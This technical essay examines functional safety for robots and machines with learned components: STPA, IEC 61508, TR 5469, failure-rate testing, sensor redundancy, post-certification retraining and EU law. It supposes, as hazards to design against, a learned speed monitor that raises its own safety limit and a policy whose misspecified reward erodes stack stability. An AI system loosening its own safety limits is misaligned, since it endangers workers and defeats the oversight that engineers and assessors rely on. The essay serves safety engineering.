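Nancy Leveson developed a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first identify the losses that people want to prevent, which can include damaged goods and worn-out workers as well as accidents. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including human ones, and list the commands each can give. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these dangerous cases.

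For the box-stacking arm, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Command | How it becomes dangerous | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Release the box | The arm gives it while the box is too far out of line | Block release beyond a set offset |
| Release the box | The arm gives it too early, and the box slides | Block release until the box is still |
| Release the box | The arm leaves it out, backs away and pulls the stack over | Confirm release before the arm moves away |
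| Hold the box | The gripper stops holding before the arm has stopped | Keep the vacuum until the arm is at rest |
| Raise the hourly target | The supervisor gives it without adding people at the conveyor | Tie the target to the number of loaders |

No component has to fail in any of these rows, so the method is well suited to a policy that works perfectly towards a wrong objective. It also covers the supervisor, who is left out of failure-rate calculations.

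STPA can't show that the list is complete, because the analysts still have to imagine why a command might be dangerous, and a policy may find combinations they didn't consider. They also can't check the policy against the list by reading the policy. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that what a model learned may differ from what its designers wanted. Something outside the policy therefore has to enforce the requirements. A light beam can enforce the limit on the stack's lean, but a limit that depends on what is in the box needs a component that can recognise the contents.

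## Using a learned model inside the safety function

The light curtain across the pallet opening can't distinguish a pallet from a person. Every delivery breaks the beams, so the engineer has to either let the arm stop each time or suspend the curtain while a pallet passes, and then someone could walk in beside the pallet without stopping the arm. A camera with a neural network that recognises people could stop the arm for a worker and keep it running for a pallet.

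The network would then be part of the safety function, but unlike the light curtain, it has its own training target, which can also be wrong. If engineers train it to classify as many pictures as possible correctly, missing a worker counts no more than mistaking a pallet for one, and missing a single crawling worker among 10,000 walking ones hardly affects the score.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a prototype of this kind from a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich. The prototype monitors an area that a robot arm shares with driverless vehicles. The arm should stop for people but keep working when a vehicle comes near, so mistaking a person for a vehicle is the dangerous error.

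### What IEC 61508-3 expects of software

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional safety standard, assumes that engineers can write down what a program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and analyse that code. All three are hard to do for a learned detector.

The requirement "detect every person" is incomplete without a definition of a person. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI, gives the example of someone in a wheelchair. Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification. Their project uses the training data in place of an exact specification. To organise the data, they list the conditions in which the detector has to work, including lighting, dust, and walking speeds of up to 1.6 m/s. Such a list can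 reveal that the data contain no pictures taken in dim light, but it can't reveal a case that nobody thought to list, such as a worker carrying a mattress.

For a light curtain, an engineer can trace the requirement "stop the arm when a beam breaks" to a few lines of code and a test, and can trace any line back to the requirement it serves. But no single weight in a neural network corresponds to "detect a person carrying a ladder". Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that engineers therefore struggle to find the root cause of a wrong output.

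The standard also has testers run every statement and branch of a program. A typical image network performs the same series of multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all of its code. A tester could therefore reach nearly full coverage and still have very little idea which people the network misses.

Much of IEC 61508-3 still applies to learned models. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, which reviews the standard's tables, error-detecting codes, guaranteed response times, fixed memory allocation and version control suit AI as well as they suit other software. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can follow the usual coding rules, but the trained weights, which determine the network's behaviour, are the difficulty.

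### Table A.2 and fault correction

Table A.2 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its techniques for software architecture. The table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer may still use it at those levels, but has to justify doing so.

The entry covers only AI used for fault correction, which means responding to a fault while the system runs, for example by working out how to keep a machine going after a sensor fails. Morikawa and Matsubara connect the poor rating with dynamic reconfiguration, in which software changes its own arrangement during operation. A person detector with fixed weights does neither, so the entry doesn't settle whether a safety function may use one.

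Morikawa and Matsubara nevertheless believe that the standards exclude learned components in another way, because they don't allow a software requirement to include a probability that it won't be met. "Detect at least 99.99% of people" is such a requirement, and a learned detector can hardly have any other kind. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the entries on AI and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions.

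### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI along two axes. The usage level describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | A camera network stops the arm |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network reports that the camera lens is getting dirty |
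| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that triggers the stop |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for an engineer to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The box-stacking policy changes how often the speed monitor has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer reads box labels |

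The technology class describes how well engineers can justify using the AI. Engineers can fully apply existing functional safety standards to Class I AI, such as the arithmetic libraries. They can't fully apply those standards to Class II, but they can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. A general-purpose model that judges whether any scene "looks dangerous" would probably be Class III.

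One of the report's examples is a driverless truck that carries materials around a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network, which estimates the distance to each point in the picture. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and triggers a protective stop if it finds one. The network is at usage level A1 because the protective stop depends on its output. The report puts it in Class II because engineers can identify a method for each property it needs, such as robustness when the surroundings change. Identifying suitable methods doesn't show that they achieve a particular SIL, and the example includes no failure rate.

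The scheme also applies to learned controllers outside the safety function. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, which a policy rewarded for boxes per hour can do. If the policy is in Class III, the scheme has no adequate methods at level C. At level D, ordinary risk reduction is enough for every class. An engineer could argue for level D by isolating the policy and designing each safety function for constant demands, top speed and the heaviest load. An assessor might still object that a policy able to create demands has an effect on the safety function.

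### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469 only gives guidance. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow it. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, says the first part sets requirements for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, under the protection of a conventional safety function, and as a tool for developing safety functions. This part is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508 or ISO 13849-1.

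The second part contains guidance, and the third contains examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, which will also cover how security threats can affect safety.

The work is well advanced but slow. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* lists the first part as registered in May 2024. The third part reached the committee draft stage, and voting and comments on that draft ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a Serbian standards listing. That same month, Kurzidem and colleagues called the specification the most promising one in development but wrote that nobody could use it yet. They borrowed their development process from ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

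### Ladkin's objection

TR 5469 describes AI as a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that draws inferences from it, such as predictions. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, compares such a model to an oracle. Ordinary software queries the oracle and uses the answer. Only the oracle needs new safety methods, because the software that queries it can follow IEC 61508.

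He objects that adaptive feedback control works differently. One of his examples is an experimental NASA MD-11 airliner that pilots could fly using engine thrust alone. They moved the controls as usual, and a neural network that kept adapting during the flight turned their inputs into thrust commands. The network's output was a command that moved the aircraft, not a prediction, and the movement changed the sensor readings the network received next. The network was the controller, so it was one of the main influences on safety, whereas the report's "algorithm" has no safety role of its own.

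Engineers can measure an oracle's errors on a fixed set of pictures because a wrong answer about one picture doesn't alter the next, but a controller's errors change its next input. If a balancing controller tips a walking robot slightly too far, the resulting posture may not have been in any test set.

Ladkin concedes that a prediction is only the report's example of an output and that he has not examined others, so he has found a gap in the report more than an error. His argument matters little for a person detector, because a safety controller that checks ten times a second whether anyone is in the cell is using the detector as an oracle. It matters much more for humanoids, whose safe state depends on a feedback controller that may itself be learned.

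### How much testing would be enough?

If engineers can't analyse a detector, they can try to measure its failure rate. Suppose it fails at a constant rate λ. The probability that it works for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the engineers need this probability to be no more than 5%, so

t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Hours without a failure | Years for one detector |
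|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 |

The limit is 10⁻⁶ per hour for performance level d and 10⁻⁷ per hour for level e. A single failure raises the test time required for level d from 3 million to 4.7 million hours, and if engineers retrain the detector after that failure, they have a new model to test.

It is better to count entries than hours, because the model can't miss a person while the cell is empty. If somebody enters the box-stacking cell every two hours, a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means missing one entry in 500,000. To demonstrate that rate, the engineers would need about 1.5 million entries without a miss.

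Carmakers are discussing a much easier target. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Li Bo, a Chinese standards researcher, puts the permitted failure rate for automated driving at one incident per 10,000 operating hours. That is 100 times the limit for level d, although an "incident" need not be dangerous. Li adds that engineers still have to divide this rate among the AI subsystems. If ten subsystems share it equally, each needs 300,000 hours of testing.

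Dividing a system's risk target among its parts is hard. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the risk target for the whole vehicle into error rates for its parts. Kurzidem and colleagues had the same difficulty with their robot arm. They considered it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model at the start, so they chose to refine them during development.

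### Why more testing doesn't rescue the highest claims

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this method for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft systems that are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. Testing for that rate directly would take far too long. Developers could instead fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability, but as they neared the target rate they would need to observe failures that almost never happen.

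The other workaround is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. Butler and Finelli argue that if each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours of operation, multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the programs fail independently. They add that testing for independence means looking for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures of the finished system are supposed to be. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

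Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning. Suppose we begin with no opinion about λ, treating all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half, so a detector that has worked perfectly for a year has an even chance of doing so for another year. Its chance of working perfectly for another century is about 1%. Littlewood and Strigini also examined good development methods and experience with similar products, and found that neither could justify the highest reliability claims.

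These arguments are strongest for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Level d allows a rate 1,000 times higher, and it is practical for many machines to accumulate 342 years of operation between them. However, those hours may not be good evidence for a person detector.

### Fleets

A fleet of 342 identical detectors would collect the 3 million hours in a year of operation, and a fleet of 1,000 would do so in about four months. This assumes that every detector runs the same version and that the sites resemble those where the detector will be used next. Hours collected in bright new warehouses, for example, offer little evidence about how it will perform in a dim old one.

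It also assumes that staff notice every missed detection. Most missed detections hurt nobody, because the arm happens to be at the other end of the cell, so they can easily go unnoticed. If staff notice only one in ten, 3 million hours without a recorded missed detection support a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶.

One solution is to keep using the light curtain for protection and run the camera beside it with no control over the machinery. Whenever something breaks the beams and the camera reports nobody, the system logs a possible miss. Someone then has to check the recordings, because pallets break the beams too. The warehouse would stay as safe as before during the trial, and the engineers could count misses without waiting for accidents.

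Even a good fleet record may not last. If the detector recognises people partly by their yellow vests and the company switches to grey ones, every camera in the fleet could start to miss people on the same morning. This would be a systematic failure, and the earlier operating hours would contain no sign of it.

### Simulation

A simulator can produce 1.5 million entries in much less time and stage situations that rarely happen. Suppose one entry in 10,000 is by someone crawling after a dropped tool. A test of 10,000 ordinary entries would include about one crawl, while a simulator can run 10,000 of them. If the detector misses 1% of these, crawling adds

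0.0001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

misses per entry, half of what level d allows in this cell.

The result depends on the estimate of how often people crawl. If they actually crawl in one entry in 1,000, crawling alone exceeds the limit fivefold. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends adding extra examples of rare but serious events to the test data. It also notes that any such statistics depend on the test data sufficiently resembling what the system will encounter in use. Simulated skin, dust and reflections may differ from real ones in ways that affect a network's output but not a person's reading of the image.

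*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* found that its statistical methods worked largely the same way for learned and conventional components, but it recommends extra care with over-fitting. If engineers retrain a detector until it passes one particular test, the pass shows only that it handles that test. They need fresh data for the final measurement and can use it only once.

### Starting from a prior belief

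Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Littlewood and others developed, uses a small part of that knowledge and assumes the worst about the rest.

Suppose the engineers believe with probability θ that the detector's failure rate is no higher than ε, a goal stricter than the limit p they have to demonstrate. They claim nothing else. The least favourable belief consistent with this puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the remainder just above p, where a bad detector is hardest to tell from a good one. After t hours without failure, their confidence that the rate is below p is

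θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)].

Setting this to 95% gives

t = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷ per hour:

| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Hours without a failure needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

The method can cut the testing to about a quarter, but only for engineers who were already 90% sure. In the last row, they assumed what the testing was meant to show. Engineers might base such a belief about a hand-written safety program on decades of similar programs developed in the same way. Learned person detectors have no comparable history, so 90% would be hard to defend. The method also still assumes that conditions are the same in testing and in use.

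Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial. A sensible use here is to rule out detectors, since a few thousand staged entries can prove that a detector falls far short of level d but can't prove that it meets that level.

### Detectors on sale and in laboratories

The clearest certificate is for a different kind of camera, Sick's safeVisionary2, which has performance level c according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. It measures distance by timing reflected light and checks whether anything is inside a protective field, so it doesn't need to recognise a person. Level c is one step below what ISO 10218 requires for the box-stacking arm.

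Makers of learned detectors describe their products in terms other than performance levels. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA* advertises a deep-learning camera certified under GS-Bau-70, a German test scheme. LUIS Technology calls another product the "first safe AI camera" and "safety ready". The company states a delay of less than 120 milliseconds, during which a person walks up to 19 cm.

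Certifiers have been interested in learned detectors for some years. Singer and Pöchgraber's 2023 talk at the testing company TÜV Austria, *AI CAM VISION*, addressed the safety certification of deep-learning person detection. Fraunhofer's prototypes are still research. This evidence is too limited to rule out that some learned detector has a performance level, but a buyer should ask for the level, the function it covers and the test conditions.

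Published failure data are just as scarce. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a Swedish thesis, describes a network trained to decide whether someone approaching a hazardous area had permission to enter. The best version was right 97% of the time, with a small group of people in an unchanging setting. Its errors include people wrongly turned away, which is a nuisance but not a danger. If every error had been dangerous, the network would have failed once in 33 decisions, compared with one in 500,000 for level d in the box-stacking cell. An accuracy of 97% is therefore weak evidence that a network is reliable enough for a safety function, though the thesis presents its system as a concept.

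Ladkin describes how an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a street in Arizona in March 2018. The sensors had detected her, but in the last five seconds the software kept changing its classification of her and starting again. Uber's 40 test cars had been in 37 incidents in the preceding year and a half, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many hours they drove.

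The accident also shows why the error rate on single pictures is a poor guide to a detector's safety. Pictures taken during one entry show the same person in the same clothes and light, so whatever causes a miss in the first is likely to cause one in the second. For a detector that misses a person in 10% of pictures, the probability of ten misses in a row is therefore likely to be higher than the 10⁻¹⁰ it would be if the misses were independent.

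### Adding a conventional sensor

If either of two sensors can stop the arm, one can detect a person the other misses. The camera and laser scanner in the earlier example each missed one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million entries, which would satisfy level d.

Now suppose that 1% of entries are hard for both sensors, perhaps because the person is crouching behind a pallet. In these, each sensor misses 5% of people, and in the rest 0.05%. Each still misses about one person in 1,000 overall. But the probability that both miss is

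0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025,

or one in 40,000. The pair fails 25 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests and more than 12 times too often for level d, although neither sensor influences the other.

The second sensor should therefore have different weaknesses from the first. A light curtain, for example, is unaffected by unusual clothing or a dark background. Fraunhofer IKS instead uses a monitor that looks for separate body parts, so it can find people who are mostly hidden. This helps with the person behind the pallet, but a dirty lens would blind both the detector and the monitor.

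Using several learned detectors is riskier still. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous errors in three or more might count as a "safe fault", a term from car electronics for combinations of faults so unlikely that they need no further measures. They require the components to be independent, with either different inputs or different models, data and teams. That is good advice, but the safe-fault rule comes from hardware, where parts wear out at different times, whereas an unusual image reaches all three detectors at once and may make them fail together. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests using simulation to show that networks have no common failures. Butler and Finelli's argument implies that simulation can at most put an upper bound on the rate of such failures, and only for the situations simulated.

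How the sensors are combined matters as much as how different they are. ifm's *Enhanced driving safety with AI camera for person detection* describes a system for construction machines that pairs a distance sensor with an AI camera, which removes most false alarms by distinguishing a person from a pile of earth. If a machine ignores every obstacle that the camera classes as earth, it stops for a person only when both sensors are right. If each sensor misses one person in 1,000, the machine would fail to stop about once in 500 encounters, twice as often as with the distance sensor alone.

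The box-stacking cell has the same conflict. If the light curtain can always stop the arm, a camera error endangers nobody, but the arm also stops for every pallet. If the camera can override the curtain, the arm keeps running, but people's safety depends on the camera's neural network.

A compromise is to let the camera override the curtain only while the drives limit the arm to a low speed. At 0.43 m/s with a full box, the arm could hit the chest of a worker the camera missed without exceeding the 2016 specification's limit, provided the worker could move back. To protect a forehead or a trapped chest as well, the arm would have to slow to about 0.16 m/s during each delivery.

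## Controllers that change after certification

Suppose an assessor approves the box-stacking cell together with a camera that can override the light curtain while the arm moves slowly. The approval applies to the cell as it was when assessed, and it rests on four assumptions. The software stays at the version the assessor examined. The warehouse uses the cell for its stated purpose, stacking boxes of up to 15 kg. The surroundings, including the lighting and the height of the pallets, stay as the documents describe them. Before anyone changes the software, use or surroundings, an engineer works out what the change could affect.

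IEC 61508 requires such an impact analysis for every modification to a safety-related system. Engineers then return to the earliest development stage the modification affects and repeat the work from there. In HSE's study, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents.

For hand-written code, the analysis can be short. An engineer who edits the routine that reads the gate switch can list the other routines that use its result and retest only those. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight at once, so the engineer can't be sure that any part of the network's behaviour has stayed the same.

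### Four kinds of change

| Case | Fixed version | Stated use | Known environment | Impact analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, changing surroundings | Holds | Holds | Fails | Nothing prompts one, because the machine is the same |
| Periodic retraining | Fails at each release | Usually holds | Holds only if the new data match the site | Possible, but has to cover the whole model |
| Learning on the machine | Fails continuously | May drift | May drift | Too slow to precede each change |
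| New tasks by instruction | Holds | Fails | Often fails, because new tasks bring new objects | Nothing prompts one, because nobody installs software |

A frozen model has fixed parameters, but the warehouse around it may change. If a new supplier delivers glossy boxes, a policy trained on plain cardboard might misjudge their edges and grip them off-centre. Conventional safety functions depend on their surroundings too. If staff store empty pallets beside the light curtain, people can stand on them and reach over it. An engineer can foresee that and write a rule to keep the floor clear, because the way a light curtain works shows which surroundings matter. Nobody can write a complete list of the surroundings that matter to a learned person detector, as the grey vests example showed.

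Periodic retraining can improve a detector on average and still make it worse for some people. Suppose a test of 100,000 entries includes 1,000 by people crawling. The old version misses 40 people who walk and 10 who crawl, while the new one misses 10 who walk and 30 who crawl. Total misses fall from 50 to 40, but the new version misses three times as many people who crawl.

Each release also restarts the collection of operating evidence. Ruling out a failure rate above the limit for performance level d takes about 3 million operating hours without a failure. With monthly releases, each detector runs a given version for about 730 hours, so the manufacturer would need more than 4,100 detectors in service to collect those hours before the next release.

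When a controller learns on the machine, the engineer can't analyse each change beforehand, but can decide which values the learning may alter. Suppose the speed monitor raised its own limit by 1% a week to avoid unnecessary stops. After a year, the limit would have risen from 2 to 3.4 m/s, and the arm would need 0.77 seconds to stop. A person walks 1.23 m in that time, so someone crossing the light curtain, 0.93 m away, could reach the arm before it stopped. If learning can alter only the policy, the limit stays at 2 m/s and the curtain is still far enough away.

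A general-purpose policy can take on a new task without any change to its software. If a warehouse supervisor tells a robot to unpack a crate of kitchen knives, a change procedure triggered by software updates never starts. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and may also add an arm or a hand. The warehouse would have to decide in advance which objects and tasks the approval covers, and treat instructions outside that scope as modifications.

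### Which safety arguments survive

The argument for a conventional safety function depends on a few physical quantities, so a change to the policy affects the argument only if it alters one of them.

| Change | Effect on the safety argument |
|---|---|
| The policy takes new paths at the same speed and load | None, because the engineer measured the separation distance from the edge of the arm's reach |
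| The policy triggers the speed monitor every hour instead of once in ten years | None if the engineer assumed constant demands; otherwise the calculated accident rate is about 20 times too low |
| The policy lifts two boxes instead of one | Braking from 2 m/s takes 0.53 seconds instead of 0.40 |
| Someone fits a gripper that is 20 cm longer | The hazard zone grows by 20 cm, and the gripper moves faster at the same joint speeds |
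| Someone raises the speed limit from 2 to 2.5 m/s | The light curtain has to stand 1.09 m away instead of 0.93 m |
| The arm picks up a metal sheet | The force limits for blunt contact no longer apply |

The longer gripper shows how a change can make a working safety function give the wrong result. If the safety controller calculates the gripper's speed using a reach of 1.3 m but the true reach is now 1.5 m, it will get 2 m/s when the tip is moving at 2.3 m/s.

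Engineers can protect the safety argument by replacing an assumption about the policy with a limit that the machine enforces. For example, a safety-rated weight sensor that prevents the arm from lifting more than 15 kg solves the two-box problem for every later version of the policy. Gripper changes and new speed limits are ordinary modifications that change control has always had to handle.

The demand rate needs more care because assuming constant demands doesn't account for situations the monitor misses, and a new policy may enter those situations more often. An impact analysis for a retrained policy should therefore examine where its movements have changed, even if the hardware calculation still holds.

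For a walking robot, much less of the safety case still holds after retraining. The robot's safe state depends on its balancing controller, so retraining that controller means showing again that every stop is safe. Retraining only the task policy can also affect the safety case if the robot learns to carry boxes further from its body, because this makes balancing harder.

### A neural network that adapted in flight

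In the 2000s, NASA tested an experimental controller that learned during flight on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with canards, which are small extra wings near the front. Unlike a machine that can simply stop, the aircraft had to keep flying. The controller compared the aircraft's motion with the motion specified by a reference model, and a neural network added corrections to reduce the difference. The network kept adjusting its weights so that it could compensate if damage changed how the aircraft handled.

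NASA couldn't test every state the network might reach. Engineers tested the software in simulation and restricted the flight conditions for the experiments. They also used a limiter that let the network's corrections move freely only within a narrow window, which could shift only slowly. If the network's commands stayed outside the window too long, the system switched the network off. The pilot could also return to the conventional controls.

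The team then simulated a jammed tail surface in flight, and pilots flew in formation with and without the adaptation. According to NASA's 2007 report on these flights, adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

The limiter restricted how large and how sudden the network's corrections could be, but it didn't guarantee that they would help. The fallback was also unusually good. Because the jam was simulated, ending the experiment gave the pilot back a healthy aircraft. With real damage, switching off the network would have left the pilot to fly a damaged aircraft without it. The flights are therefore better evidence that a learning controller can be contained during a test than that it can be relied on in an emergency.

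### Learning within limits: ISO/TR 22100-5

The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 applies the risk assessment of ISO 12100 to machines that learn. It describes two stages, training and then autonomous operation. Its examples of machine learning without safety implications include a herbicide sprayer that learns to improve its spraying.

The scope of ISO's report excludes machines whose learning is designed to take them beyond specified limits, with unpredictable effects. It also excludes AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. The exclusions don't prohibit these designs, but the report gives no method to a designer who builds such a machine.

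The box-stacking policy fits the scope if something holds it within limits. Its designers didn't intend it to exceed them, but that intention offers little protection if the reward is wrong, so the drives and the safety controller should enforce the limits. A general-purpose policy is harder to fit within the scope, because someone would first have to specify limits for tasks that nobody has yet requested.

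The 2021 report may soon have more influence. According to IBF Solutions, an Austrian machinery-safety company, the report's contents also appear in the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, whose risk assessment section discusses unintended self-developing behaviour.

### What EU law requires of machines that learn

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the machinery regulation whose stopping rules appeared earlier, applies from 20 January 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, raised concerns that software updates can alter a machine's behaviour after it is sold and that manufacturers may be unable to assess all the risks of machine learning before sale.

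Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists products that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. It includes safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine and does not sell them separately, but the notified body then assesses only the system. To justify the stricter procedure, the European Union cites these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

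The box-stacking policy isn't on this list because its function is to move boxes, while other equipment protects people. A policy with a misspecified reward can therefore reach the market without a notified body examining the reward. This is defensible if independent safety functions limit what the policy can do, but much less defensible for a robot that needs a learned controller to stay upright.

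Section 1.2.1 of Annex III reaches further. It covers the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy, whether or not the learning performs a safety function. The manufacturer has to ensure three things:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
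- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.

Engineers can keep a robot within a set movement space using the motion limits described earlier. Restricting it to a set task is much harder, because pouring bleach and pouring water involve the same movements. Mahler notes that a robot's tasks and space often change with its user's wishes, and expects technical standards to specify how the limits can adapt.

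The same section restricts learning in every control system. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. The speed monitor that raised its own limit by 1% a week would break this rule. The control system must also keep a log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.

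A later change requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Retraining that the manufacturer planned therefore isn't a substantial modification. Its risks belong in the original risk assessment, which has to cover hazards that are foreseeable as part of the machine's intended evolution. But if the objective is misspecified, a planned update could teach the arm to build leaning stacks. Nobody would have foreseen that hazard, and the definition wouldn't trigger a new assessment because the update was planned.

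### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a detector that keeps learning after it is sold. Most detectors are trained and then frozen, and people disagree about whether the phrase covers them.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that they do. In its view, the Regulation concerns a system's capability to adapt, and a trained model's behaviour evolved during training even if its parameters no longer change. The reasons for stricter assessment support this reading, since a frozen network can be as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that is still learning. DTI's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives the example of a safety camera that detects people around robots, and does not limit it to cameras that keep learning. DTI is a Danish institute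 whose certification arm is a notified body. Both organisations sell assessments of such systems, so a broad reading would bring them business.

The wording of Annex I suggests that not every trained model is self-evolving, because otherwise the annex would only have needed to mention machine learning. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. Intertek also relies on a frozen network's ability to respond to new patterns, but a light curtain responds to people it has never detected before without being self-evolving.

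A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, which favours exemption. But nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense, so it arguably doesn't meet the second condition. The narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of the words, but the broad reading better fits the stated purpose.

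The dispute may matter less for a person-detecting camera sold separately, because a learned one would probably need a notified body under either reading. Part B of Annex I also lists protective devices that detect people, and their manufacturers can avoid a notified body only if harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its requirements, fully cover the product. The European Commission's minutes, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), confirm that delays in writing standards create no exemption. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the Regulation yet.

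The dispute matters more when a manufacturer builds its own frozen detector into a machine without selling the detector separately. Part B lists products rather than the systems inside them, so the built-in detector appears to need third-party assessment only if it counts as self-evolving. The duties to record safety decisions and to keep the machine correctable also depend on that classification.

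An official answer on whether a frozen safety model counts as self-evolving may take time. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions. Even when finished, the guide won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Until the Court does so, a manufacturer takes less legal risk by treating a frozen safety model as self-evolving.

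### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including some AI safety components in products. The duties include requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They apply directly for products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, but for products in Section B, lawmakers have to write corresponding requirements into the law for that product.

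The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B, effective 27 July 2026. The Commission must now adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

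The legislators' main stated reason was that the two laws overlap. They wanted simpler rules suited to the machinery sector, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the machine that contains it. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet the machinery regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

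Trade unions opposed the move. In Social Europe, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation argue that it leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties until the delegated acts arrive. They write that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace one. They add that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate work, and the amendment's recitals describe several. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, asked for evidence that the earlier arrangement had disproportionately burdened manufacturers.

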